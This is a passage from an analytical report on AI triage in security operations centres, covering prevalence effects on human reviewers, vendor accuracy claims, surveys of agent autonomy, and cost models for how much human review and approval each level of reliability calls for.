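The human-factors researchers Sawyer and Hancock tested the effect with email attacks in 2018. Participants did simulated office work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60 per person). The attacks succeeded significantly more often in the 1% group, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each tenfold cut in the rate lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. This pattern can't hold at ever lower rates, because accuracy would eventually fall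 below zero, and the experiment tested no rate below 1%.

Sawyer and Hancock called the result a "prevalence paradox". Better automation stops more attacks before they reach a person, so those that remain are rarer and the person is more likely to miss them.

The paradox reduces the benefit of better automation but doesn't usually cancel it. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks and the person behind it misses 30% of the rest, so 3% of all attacks succeed. A better filter stops 99%, and because a tenth as many attacks now reach the person, they miss 40% of them. Only 0.4% of all attacks now succeed. That is more than the 0.3% that would succeed if the person still missed 30%, but much less than 3%. The better filter would let more attacks succeed overall only if the person's miss rate rose more than tenfold, which is impossible when it starts at 30%.

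In alert triage, the effect depends on which alerts people read. In the running example, attacks make up 0.1% of all alerts but 8% of those the system escalates, so analysts who handle escalations see attacks more often than they would without the system. Analysts who check closed alerts see attacks far less often, and even less often as the system's miss rate falls.

Attackers could also cause the effect deliberately. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) describes "prevalence denial" attacks, which flood a SOC with harmless alerts so that analysts pay less attention to the one that matters.

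### Why people miss rare targets

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each comparison was between people searching for a rare target and people searching for one present about half the time. The paper separated two possible causes of misses. People may become worse at telling targets from other things, or they may demand more evidence before they report a target.

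The researchers found a large change in how much evidence people demanded. The effect size was 1.80, meaning the average shift was 1.8 times the typical spread between participants. People's ability to tell targets apart barely changed (an effect of 0.13, not statistically significant). Shifts tended to be larger in small studies, so 1.80 may be too high, but the researchers think unpublished results are unlikely to overturn the finding. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less affected than novices.

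The table shows the effect of such a shift on a hypothetical reviewer. The reviewer's ability is the same in every row, and only the amount of evidence the reviewer needs before reporting an attack changes.

| Evidence the reviewer demands | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts wrongly flagged | Total errors in 1,000 alerts, 10 of them attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| More | 22% | 4% | 39 |
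| Much more | 39% | 1% | 15 |

When attacks are rare, demanding more evidence reduces the total number of errors. This would be the right choice if both kinds of error were equally harmful. But a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm, and here the number of missed attacks almost quadruples. More training in recognising attacks may therefore do little, because the reviewer could already recognise them.

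### Feedback

Caruso and colleagues also examined what happens when people learn after each decision whether it was right. The shift was larger with this feedback, by 0.97 on the same scale, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 1.86. This is probably because people nearly always learn that there was nothing to find when targets are rare. Summaries after a whole block of decisions had no reliable effect, but this evidence comes from a single publication.

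Analysts rarely find out immediately whether they were right to close an alert, so the problem may be less severe in a SOC than in laboratory experiments with constant feedback. The finding also suggests that a SOC should not praise reviewers each time they correctly agree that an alert was harmless.

The effect can reverse when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories and began to include borderline cases in a category when it became rare. In a SOC, this would mean more false alarms and fewer misses. Judging an alert is at least as much like sorting items as like searching a picture, so it is hard to predict which way analysts would shift.

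In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 people recruited at an American university judged security alerts and received no feedback. The alerts were about logins from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time. Each person saw 50 alerts, of which half were harmless in one group and 86% in the other. The median participant caught 83% of the real attacks in the first group and 86% in the second. The averages were 78% and 69%, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only seven attacks per person in the second group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Attacks were also far more common than in Sawyer and Hancock's 1% group.

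The second group took 40% longer, and its median precision was 33%, against 80% for the first. False alarms slowed the second group's work, but its lower precision mostly follows from Bayes' rule. The reported averages imply that both groups wrongly escalated about a quarter of their harmless alerts, and the second group had more of them.

### Planted targets as a remedy

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they had not looked at (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Having two people search has had mixed results. Asking people to pick the item most like the target removed the effect, but they then picked something in every picture, even when there was no target. When researchers also asked whether the chosen item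 really was a target, the effect came back.

Becker and colleagues tested the more promising method of mixing in extra pictures that are known to contain a target. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In the experiments, students searched for letters, such as a T among many Ls. In one with 81 students, the extra pictures, known as probe trials, raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, which reduced the miss rate by about a fifth. In another with 32 students, the share rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, which reduced the miss rate by about a quarter. False alarms did not increase noticeably.

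The improvement was limited to the kinds of target the researchers planted. When students searched for both T and O but the probe trials contained only one of the letters, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had been seeing most often and did not search more of each picture, which may explain this limit. Students did better when they were told afterwards where the target had been, but they also improved without this feedback.

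The most natural way to apply the method in a SOC would be to seed attacks, which a centre may already do to measure its miss rate. If the letter experiments are a guide, planting familiar kinds of attack would help reviewers find more attacks of those kinds, but not attacks unlike any they had seen. Varying the planted attacks should help, but each kind would then appear less often, and in the experiments the benefit shrank as the planted target became rarer.

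Planting enough cases is another obstacle. In the experiment with 81 students, a quarter of the pictures in the test block were probes, which doubled the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. A reviewer who checks 500 closed alerts a day would need about 56 planted attacks to raise the share of attacks to just 10%. Preparing them at half an hour each would take 28 hours a day, so the SOC would have to reuse stored alerts, which reviewers might start to recognise.

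It is also uncertain whether an effect measured on letters applies to investigations that take ten minutes and several database searches. Guidetti and colleagues found only three laboratory tasks designed to imitate security alert monitoring, and doubted that results from them would hold in practice. In one, participants spent 40-minute sessions watching for three suspicious addresses they had memorised. Military analysts in another study worked 10.5 hours a day.

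A SOC with a seeding programme could test the method on its own reviewers. It could plant many extra attacks in some weeks and few in others, then randomly divide a small set of separate test attacks between the two kinds of week. If reviewers caught more of the test attacks in the weeks with many extra attacks, the extra planting would be working.

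## Records and surveys from working SOCs

In an experiment, the researchers know which verdicts are wrong because they planted the errors. A working SOC rarely knows which verdicts on its alerts are wrong, so it usually records whether the AI and the analyst agreed, which is easier. Most published figures come from vendors describing their own products.

### Better context at Elastic

Elastic (2026), which sells security software, runs AI agents in its own SOC. At first their verdicts matched the reasons analysts gave when closing cases about 60% of the time. After a redesign the figure was 92%, although the model stayed the same. What changed was the information the agents get before they decide:

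- the investigation guide for the detection rule that fired, in which Elastic's engineers explain how to check such an alert
- staff data, which show whether a user joined in the last 90 days, will leave in the next 90, or works in a riskier department such as the help desk
- the reasons and notes with which analysts closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days

One agent looks for patterns in this history, a second searches the logs and reaches a verdict, and a third writes the summary. Elastic does not say how much each source of information contributed.

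Past cases help most with frequent alerts. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that called all 50 harmless would agree with the analysts 96% of the time but get the other two wrong. A rule that has not fired for a month has no such history, and its guide helps only if the engineer foresaw the situation. Frequent alerts also dominate the average. If they made up 90% of cases, raising agreement on them from 60% to 96% could produce the overall 92% with no improvement on the rest.

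The two percentages also measure different things. When agreement was 60%, analysts had stopped reading the AI's summaries, so they mostly judged cases independently. Now they read the summary first. Elastic has also added a button, "Close Case: AI Correct", that fills in the closing notes and closes the case with one click, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. If the agents were right in 80% of cases, and analysts accepted all of those verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones, agreement would be 92%. The button came after the other changes, so it probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but it could inflate any figure measured since.

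A mistake that an analyst accepts can also spread. Elastic instructs its pattern-finding agent to treat the analyst's closing reason as the truth, so one wrong closure becomes evidence for closing the next alert from the same rule. Blind reviews of a random sample of closed alerts would reveal such errors. The sample should include alerts that Elastic closes by fixed workflow without opening a case, because a comparison of case records omits them.

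### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives a more detailed record from a SOC at a large American university. Two researchers worked there as tier-1 analysts for 14 months and built an AI assistant to fit the existing work. The assistant ran on local hardware and could look up information but not change anything. In the last four months, six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, and the paper compares the assistant's drafts with the reports the analysts filed.

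| Part of the assistant's draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Text, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Recommendation | 74 (69%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |

The 91% therefore shows that analysts found the drafts useful, not that the verdicts were right. Most of the verdicts that analysts changed were ones the assistant had marked uncertain. It marked 40 tickets this way, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule about Cloudflare tunnels, which connect a private computer to the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels on their own devices, but the assistant had no tool that could provide this information. A record of past cases, like Elastic's, might have supplied it.

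The analysts agreed with the assistant's "harmless" verdict on all 38 tickets. Even if they had judged every ticket independently and correctly, a sample this small would rule out only an error rate above about 8% among closed alerts.

Analysts used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks. It reported its lookup results as text, and analysts would not accept them even when they were correct. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. The model could not produce images, so it could not fabricate a screenshot the way it could a written result. By the last four weeks, analysts were using the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets. They had also begun writing their own instructions for it, so the screenshots may not account for all of the increase.

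A screenshot makes it easy to confirm that the evidence is genuine, but it doesn't show that the assistant looked in the right place. On 12 tickets, the assistant's lookups returned nothing, and analysts had to identify the device, the user or the content of the traffic themselves.

The researchers estimate that the assistant saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket. The estimate relies partly on memory, because nobody had timed the manual work.

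| Analyst | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's own estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes for a usual ticket |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20–30 for a complex one |

The measured times include interruptions, which makes the saving look smaller. But analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

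An earlier test by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, also found a time saving of about 40%. Two researchers handled eight tickets themselves, each once by hand and once with the assistant. The assistant cut the time by 56% when they worked by hand first, but by only 4% when they used the assistant first, because they already knew the answer when they did the ticket by hand. Comparing only first attempts removes this effect, but it means comparing four tickets with four different ones. On that basis, tickets took an average of 10 minutes with the assistant and 16 without, a saving of 37%.

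Both studies measure help with gathering evidence and writing reports. Analysts at the security provider eSentire used an earlier chatbot, ChatGPT-4, for the same kind of help. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* reports that 45 analysts there asked it more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text.

### Stellar Cyber's 99.7% agreement

In August 2026 the vendor Stellar Cyber announced that its triage software had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time. According to Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, the result comes from 124 days of customer trials covering 138,475 alerts. At that rate, the software and the analysts would have disagreed on about 415 alerts.

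Other published counts suggest far fewer. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports that the software closed 8,047 alerts, or 64% of its verdicts, and escalated 1,875. That implies about 12,570 verdicts, 0.3% of which is about 38. Yet Stellar Cyber applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts, which would mean about 88,600 closures. The software may have given no verdict on most alerts, since the product's manual, Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage*, states that by default it analyses only cases with a critical severity score.

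The agreement rate alone does not give the miss rate, whichever count of disagreements is used. Even with the smaller count of 38, and if nearly all 1,875 escalations were correct, the miss rate would depend on what the disagreements were about and how many closed alerts the analysts checked.

| Closed alerts that analysts checked | What the 38 disagreements were | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | False alarms | 0% |
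| All | Missed attacks | 2% |
| A random tenth | Missed attacks | 17% |
| None | False alarms | Unknown |

The 99.7% agreement would be a very good result if analysts had investigated every alert without seeing the software's verdict, but the announcement does not say that they did. The manual recommends prioritizing alerts that the software marks as true positive or inconclusive, though it also advises regularly reviewing those marked false positive. If the trials counted every verdict that nobody overrode as agreement, the 99.7% could include thousands of closures that nobody checked.

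The alerts also differed from those in the running example. The software escalated 15% of them as true positives, which is 150 times the prevalence of attacks in the example. This may be partly because the manual counts violations of company policy as true positives.

### Other vendors' accuracy figures

CrowdStrike reports that its Charlotte AI agreed with the company's own experts on more than 98% of triage decisions. The company trained the system on millions of such decisions, so the figure partly measures how well the system imitates those experts, including any mistakes they make consistently.

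CrowdStrike's later *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* is more informative because it separates confident verdicts from doubtful ones. It tests a model that reasons step by step before giving a verdict. On real Windows alerts that were not in its training data, the model was right 82.6% of the time, compared with about 55–71% for leading general-purpose models. When it closed only the alerts it was most confident about, it closed 64.8% of the false positives, and 98% of the alerts it closed were harmless. A version that gave its verdict without reasoning first could close only 21.8% of the false positives at the same precision.

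That still means a closed-alert error rate of 2%, about 200 times the rate in the running example. The comparison is unfair if attacks were common in the test. If half of the alerts were attacks, the model confidently closed only about 1.3% of the attacks, a lower miss rate than the example's 10%. CrowdStrike does not give the proportion of attacks, so a SOC can't tell from the 98% what error rate to expect on its own alerts.

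Rapid7 (2025) advertises 99.93% accuracy, but describes the figure in the text as a "benign alert closure rate". This rate does not measure how many attacks the product closes as benign.

Customers report lower agreement than vendors do. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) summarises a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for the vendor Prophet Security. Of the roughly 100 who already used AI in their SOC, 30% said its verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. Another 44% put agreement at 70–89%, and 22% at 50–69%. These are respondents' own estimates, based on different products and alerts.

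### Real attacks among low-severity alerts

Agreement rates cover only alerts that somebody judged. Intezer, whose software investigates every alert it receives, published results for 25 million alerts, including the low-severity ones that many SOCs skip. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), written for the company, reports that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that a detection tool had labelled low-severity or informational. Intezer estimates that an organisation with 450,000 alerts a year would have about 50 such threats, or one a week.

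The Hacker News (2026) gives the number as 54 and describes it as 1% of the 450,000 alerts, but 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. The figures are consistent if the 1% is a share of incidents, in which case the organisation would have about 5,400 incidents a year, or 1.2% of its alerts.

Schonberg also reports that 1.9% of low-severity alerts from endpoints (mainly staff computers and servers) were real incidents. This sounds similar but has a different denominator. At 1.9%, an analyst would find about one incident for every 53 alerts opened. The figure of 54 a year implies a far lower rate. If half of the organisation's alerts were low-severity, an analyst would have to open more than 4,000 of them to find one incident. Endpoint alerts may be much more likely than the rest to be real incidents, in which case a SOC with limited time should start with them.

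The 1% figure is also weaker support for investigating every alert than Intezer suggests. A SOC that ignored all low-severity alerts would miss about 1% of incidents, while the tier-2 analysts described in *SIR-Bench* miss 10–15% of the attacks they do investigate. One ignored incident a week can still be serious, and the number could rise if attackers learned that nobody reads these alerts.

Intezer's software also decided which alerts were real, so an attack it missed would not count as an incident. The company claims 98% accuracy for its verdicts, but if 1.2% of alerts are real, closing every alert unread would be right 98.8% of the time.

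The memory scans are better evidence, because they can find malicious code that the original alert did not show. Intezer ran 82,000 scans after endpoint alerts and found 2,600 active infections. In 51% of those, the computer's protection software had already marked the threat as "mitigated", so a SOC shouldn't treat that label as proof that an alert is safe to close. The 51% is not the software's failure rate, since computers it had cleaned successfully would not appear among the 2,600.

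Results also differ greatly between types of alert. In a separate analysis of alerts related to the use of AI, Intezer (2026) found that about 0.02% were real attacks. One detection at one customer produced 55% of the "critical" alerts about a Windows program called Expand.exe. A developer's coding agent triggered these alerts by setting up its working environment, which is normal for such a tool but matched a rule meant to detect intruders copying tools between computers.

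### Alerts that nobody investigates

Surveys show that SOCs leave many alerts unexamined, but estimates of the share vary. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a Dropzone survey in which 55% of alerts went unexamined and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every alert. BriefGlance's *AI Overload* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute finding that teams investigate just 37% of their daily alerts. Crogl, which commissioned that survey, sells an AI platform for SOCs (TechSpective, 2026). In a survey by Vectra AI, another security vendor, 63% of alerts went unaddressed, according to TechIntelPro.

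Prophet's figure is much lower, at 28% in 2026. Kohgadai (2025) reported 40% a year earlier in *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report*. The two surveys had different respondents, so the drop may not mean SOCs improved. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a paper for the training organisation SANS, says that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations.

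Part of the disagreement probably comes from what people count as an investigation. Vectra's respondents receive an average of 2,992 alerts a day and address about 1,100 of them. In Prophet's survey, a thorough investigation takes a median of about 45 minutes. At that rate, 1,100 alerts would occupy more than 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Many of Vectra's respondents must therefore be counting much quicker checks, or alerts that software closed.

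In Prophet's survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to involve a risk of data exposure, downtime or business disruption. For 34%, this happened at least three times in a year. 40% had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they lacked the staff to investigate its alerts. The figures for uninvestigated alerts exclude any alerts that a disabled rule would have raised.

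An AI system should therefore be compared with what would otherwise happen to the same alert, which often goes unopened. The simplest method in ALERT-BENCH missed 40% of attack alerts. It would be a poor replacement for a careful analyst, but catching 60% of attack alerts that nobody would have opened is a large gain, provided somebody has time to follow up the escalations.

For a whole SOC, the comparison between analysts and the automated system depends on how well the analysts choose which alerts to skip. Suppose analysts in the running example could read 45% of the day's 10,000 alerts. If they chose at random, they would see an average of 4.5 of the 10 attacks. If they chose using severity labels and experience, and skipped only one attack, they would see 9. The automated system also sends 9 attacks to people, so it would do much better than random selection. It would only match good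 selection, but people would have 109 alerts to read instead of 4,500.

The surveys don't show how many attacks are among the skipped alerts. A SOC can estimate this by investigating a random sample of those alerts before it introduces automation. Without that baseline, it can't tell whether the new system misses fewer attacks than analysts did by skipping alerts.

### How much autonomy SOCs allow

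Late in 2026 the vendor Strike48 surveyed 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 30% of teams let their agents act with high or full autonomy and 23% let them act within defined boundaries. The other 47% use human approval or have people carry out the actions.

Prophet's respondents reported more cautious use of AI, and none gave it full autonomy without supervision. Of them, 13% limited AI to read-only triage and 44% had it recommend actions for a person to carry out. Another 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and 13% also allowed medium-risk ones. Respondents to the two surveys may have similar practices, because a team that lets an agent block an address without approval could call this either "high autonomy" or "low-risk automation".

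Figures for adoption differ even more. Strike48 found that 74% of respondents had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. This apparent doubling in about six months isn't reliable, because the earlier survey had only 100 respondents and Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026) describes the 36% as organisations with agents in production for a single use case. In October, the security company Flashpoint found that 25% of teams were actively using agentic AI for defence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*.

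Human review does not always catch the AI's errors. When Microsoft's analysts had to review every verdict before closure, they often accepted the AI's verdict even though it had wrongly cleared an attack. Among the AI users in Prophet's survey, 57% require this kind of review, 40% have senior analysts check a sample, and 19% rely on accuracy figures from the vendor. Respondents could choose more than one method.

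Strike48 asked what agents would need before teams trusted them to act alone. The most common answer, given by 57% of respondents, was proven accuracy in the team's own environment over time. In Prophet's survey, only 32% of AI users tested verdicts against alerts with known answers or in red-team exercises.

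## How much human review each level of reliability calls for

In Strike48's survey, most teams wanted proof that agents were accurate before letting them act alone. Analysts have to spend time establishing that accuracy, handling the alerts a system escalates, and approving the actions it proposes. Adding up the hours for all three gives an estimate of how much work remains for people as the system's errors become rarer.

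### Hours for handling, checking and approving

A simple model of the daily total is

hours = (escalated alerts × time per alert) + (checks × time per check) + (approvals × time per approval)

In the running example, the number of escalated alerts is 10(1 − m) + 9,990f, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Suppose analysts spend 20 minutes on each, the low end of the 20–40 minutes that Tom's Hardware Italia's *10.000 alert al giorno* gives for a careful analysis. The article also puts the average SOC's volume at 10,000 alerts a day, as in the example. The next table keeps the miss rate at 10%.

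| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Attack alerts escalated | Hours of handling a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 9 | 336 |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 3.3 |

The first tenfold cut in the error rate saves 300 hours of handling a day, the second saves 30 and the third saves 3. Handling can't fall below 3 hours a day, because people still have to deal with nine real attacks.

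Each further nine of reliability takes ten times as many checks to prove the miss rate, by the rule of three. The next table assumes that the SOC repeats these checks once a year and finds no misses, and that each seeded attack takes half an hour and each closed alert ten minutes.

| Miss rate to prove | Seeded attacks | Hours a day | Random closed alerts | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 30 | 0.04 | 30,000 | 14 |
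| Below 1% | 300 | 0.4 | 300,000 | 137 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4 | 3 million | 1,370 |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 41 | 30 million | More alerts than the SOC gets in a year |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, handling takes 6 hours a day. Proving a miss rate below 0.1% with seeded attacks takes another 4 hours a day, and proving one below 0.01% takes 41. Random reviews also cover attacks that nobody thought to imitate, but proving a miss rate below 0.1% this way would require reopening about four-fifths of the year's closed alerts. A mid-sized SOC can realistically prove a miss rate below about 1% for attacks it can imitate and, with about three full-time reviewers, below 10% for attacks in general, though its system's actual miss rates may well be lower.

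If the system proposed 20 actions a day and each decision took five minutes, approvals would take under two hours a day. But approving actions within minutes requires somebody on duty day and night, which takes more than four full-time staff. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this costs nothing extra, because 36 hours of handling a day already keeps one or two analysts busy around the clock. At 0.1%, handling takes 6 hours a day and the SOC has to pay for another 18 hours of cover, so better triage makes human approval relatively more expensive.

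### Which results depend on the assumptions

Whatever times one assumes, the hours spent on false alarms fall in proportion to the false-alarm rate, and the number of checks grows tenfold with each additional nine of reliability.

The floor is much less certain, because a real attack can take far longer than 20 minutes to handle. If each took four hours, the floor would be 36 hours a day, and cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce total handling time from 69 hours a day to 39. With one attack a day instead of ten, the floor would be a tenth as high.

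The example's false-alarm rate of 1% is also better than some agents achieve. In *SIR-Bench*, the agent caught 97.1% of real attacks but wrongly escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases, or 27%. At that rate, the example would need about 890 hours of handling a day, or 111 analysts on eight-hour shifts. At AIDA's false-alarm rate of 1.2% on ALERT-BENCH, it would need about 42 hours a day. The harmless cases in the two tests may have differed in difficulty, so a SOC needs to measure its own rate before it plans staffing.

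### When to reopen a closed alert

Apart from the random sample used for measurement, a SOC should review a closed alert when

(chance it is an attack) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss if missed) > cost of the review

"Loss" here means the loss that catching the attack now would prevent. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $10. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, while analysts without the AI caught 83%. The table shows how likely an alert must be to come from an attack for a review to be worth its cost.

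| | Loss of $10,000 | Loss of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees the verdict (54% caught) | 1 in 540 | 1 in 54,000 |
| Reviewer does not see it (83% caught) | 1 in 830 | 1 in 83,000 |

Suppose, as before, that the system closes 500 alerts a day with low confidence and that these contain 80% of the missed attacks. Then one in 625 of these alerts is an attack. If each missed attack causes a loss of $10,000, reviewing these alerts saves more than it costs when the reviewers don't see the system's verdict, but not when they do.

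At a loss of $1 million, the rule calls for reviewing every closed alert, which would take about 1,650 hours a day. A SOC that gets this result should doubt the loss figure, because the system misses one attack a day, and at $1 million each the misses would cost $365 million a year. Most missed attacks presumably fail, or trigger another alert before they do much damage. Reviewing an average closed alert pays only if the average preventable loss exceeds about $120,000 without the verdict, or $180,000 with it.

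The rule also leaves out reviewers' own false alarms. In the trial, analysts wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails without the AI and 14% with it. If each false alarm takes an hour to clear up, the average cost of a review rises from $10 to $31 when analysts don't see the AI's verdict and to about $18 when they do. Reviewing the low-confidence group then saves money only when losses exceed roughly $21,000–23,000, and hiding the verdict no longer lowers that threshold.

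The same calculation gives a reason to question Bono's advice not to review emails that the agent clears. The trial's analysts took less than a minute to review an email, and one in 20 of the cleared emails was an attack. Even counting the false alarms, a review would pay if a missed attack cost more than about $330 if analysts saw the verdict, or $500 if they didn't. Bono's advice makes more sense if there are too few analysts to read everything, because an hour spent on flagged emails finds many more attacks than an hour on cleared ones. It also makes sense if the agent misses far fewer than one attack in five.

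### When an action should wait for approval

A wrong action can stop a business from working, while a wrong verdict does harm only if it leaves an attack unnoticed or wastes an analyst's time. So it makes sense to decide separately how far to trust a system's verdicts and which actions it may take on them.

Waiting for approval gives an intruder time to spread. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells fast automated response, reports that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move from the first system they accessed to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. If these breakout times followed an exponential distribution with that average, an intruder would have a 40% chance of spreading during a 15-minute wait and would almost certainly spread during an overnight one.

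Let q be the chance that the computer really is under attack, s the chance that the attacker spreads during the wait, S the added loss from spreading, and W the cost of isolating a harmless computer. Acting at once is better than waiting when

q × s × S > (1 − q) × W

The table shows how high q has to be if spreading adds $200,000 to the loss. The costs are invented, and the calculation favours waiting by assuming that the approver always decides correctly.

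| Action, with the cost if it is wrong | Approval takes 15 minutes | Approval takes 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one laptop ($200) | 0.25% | 0.1% |
| Isolate a server that takes orders ($100,000) | 55% | 33% |
| Isolate a server that runs a factory ($1 million) | 93% | 83% |

About 8% of the escalated alerts in the running example come from attacks. That share is high enough to justify isolating a laptop immediately, but far too low to justify isolating either server. The calculation also suggests that a SOC without night staff should let its software do more at night than during the day.

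Few organisations would accept having a hundred laptops isolated every day, though, even if the calculations supported it. A milder response can do less harm when an alert is false, taking a minute of the user's time instead of a morning. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks recommends reducing a user's privileges or asking for an extra login check while analysts investigate.

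Irreversible steps, such as erasing a computer, need stronger evidence, and erasing may also destroy traces that investigators need. A SOC can often get both speed and approval by letting the software isolate the computer first and asking a person before it erases anything. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since nobody can recall stolen data.

### A false alarm that disabled a repair tool

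Some actions that look reversible are hard to reverse in practice. Datto RMM is a product that IT companies use to monitor and repair their customers' computers remotely. According to Kaseya's *Cagservice.exe being flagged as malicious (Rapidstop) by Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Microsoft's antivirus software misidentified part of Datto RMM as malicious and quarantined it on 29 June 2026, after Microsoft updated the software's malware definitions. The affected computers appeared offline to the people who managed them.

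Kaseya, which makes Datto RMM, identified the problem at 15:33 UTC and recorded it as resolved at 21:00. But Microsoft's correction only prevented further quarantines. Microsoft offered no automated way to restore the file, so staff had to repair each affected computer by hand, without their usual remote tool. Kaseya does not say how many computers were affected.

The same file had triggered the same error in May, according to Kaseya's *Cagservice.exe being flagged as malicious by Antivirus Software* (2026). An approver who remembered that might have hesitated in June, but one who knew only that Microsoft considered the file malicious would probably have agreed to the quarantine.

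Recovery is much easier when the vendor plans for it. Hanspal (2026) writes in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that the antivirus software should automatically restore wrongly removed certificates once it receives a corrected update.

Even when an automated response is easy to undo, staff first have to be sure that the alarm was false. The IT provider Mechdyne describes a similar error from one New Year's Day, when security software cut off computers because of a legitimate file from the management-software company N-able. Mechdyne kept the computers offline until N-able confirmed that the file was genuine. This caution was reasonable because the SolarWinds attackers had hidden their code in the same kind of product.

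None of these accounts names an AI agent as the cause. But N-able also reports that a behavioural AI engine from the vendor SentinelOne wrongly acted against legitimate activity, leaving some computers without internet access or protection.

In all these cases, one mistake could affect many computers at once, which a calculation for a single laptop doesn't account for. It would help to limit how many computers the software can isolate without approval, for example to 20 an hour. A fast-spreading attack would also reach the limit, but a person should be involved then anyway.

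### Levels of autonomy

In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (May 2025), Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues propose five levels of autonomy modelled on those used for self-driving cars.

| Level | Autonomy score | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing automatic | Investigate and respond by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and suggests actions | Make every decision |
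| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares responses | Approve critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Carries out defined tasks | Supervise and handle exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Runs most of the SOC's work | Audit and set policy |

Level 2 means human approval, and Level 3 means human supervision. At Level 2, for example, software prepares to isolate an infected computer but waits for an analyst to approve if the computer is a critical server. The framework sets the level by task. Blocking a known malicious address scores 0.8–1.0, and investigating an attack on a previously unknown software flaw scores 0.1–0.3.

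The score comes from a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is analysts' trust in the system. All three range from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much complexity and risk count. Trust is a weighted average of the system's explainability, its past performance and the certainty of its outputs.

The formula lets a system do more as people come to trust it, but it has a serious flaw because enough trust can outweigh any risk. For a task with a complexity of 0.6, the maximum risk of 1 and weights of 0.5 each, a trust of 0.5 gives a score of 0.6, which is Level 2. Raising trust to 0.9 raises the score to 0.92, or Level 4, although a mistake would do just as much damage. With complete trust, the score is 1 for any task, however dangerous. A SOC could keep the levels and replace the formula with measured error rates and an estimate of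 the damage from a wrong action.

### The case for permanent human approval

In Rowe's article, Petrillo of BlueVoyant argues that complete autonomy is the wrong goal because alerts are noisy, evidence is scattered across tools and some cases need judgement. Petrillo would let AI triage alerts and recommend responses, but keep people in control of carrying them out.

The limits of measurement strengthen this argument. A SOC can't prove the very low miss rates that would justify leaving a system unsupervised, and attackers and software updates can change a rate after the SOC has measured it. Good triage also leaves analysts enough time to approve actions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, analysts in the running example have only 19 escalations a day and could examine every proposed action carefully.

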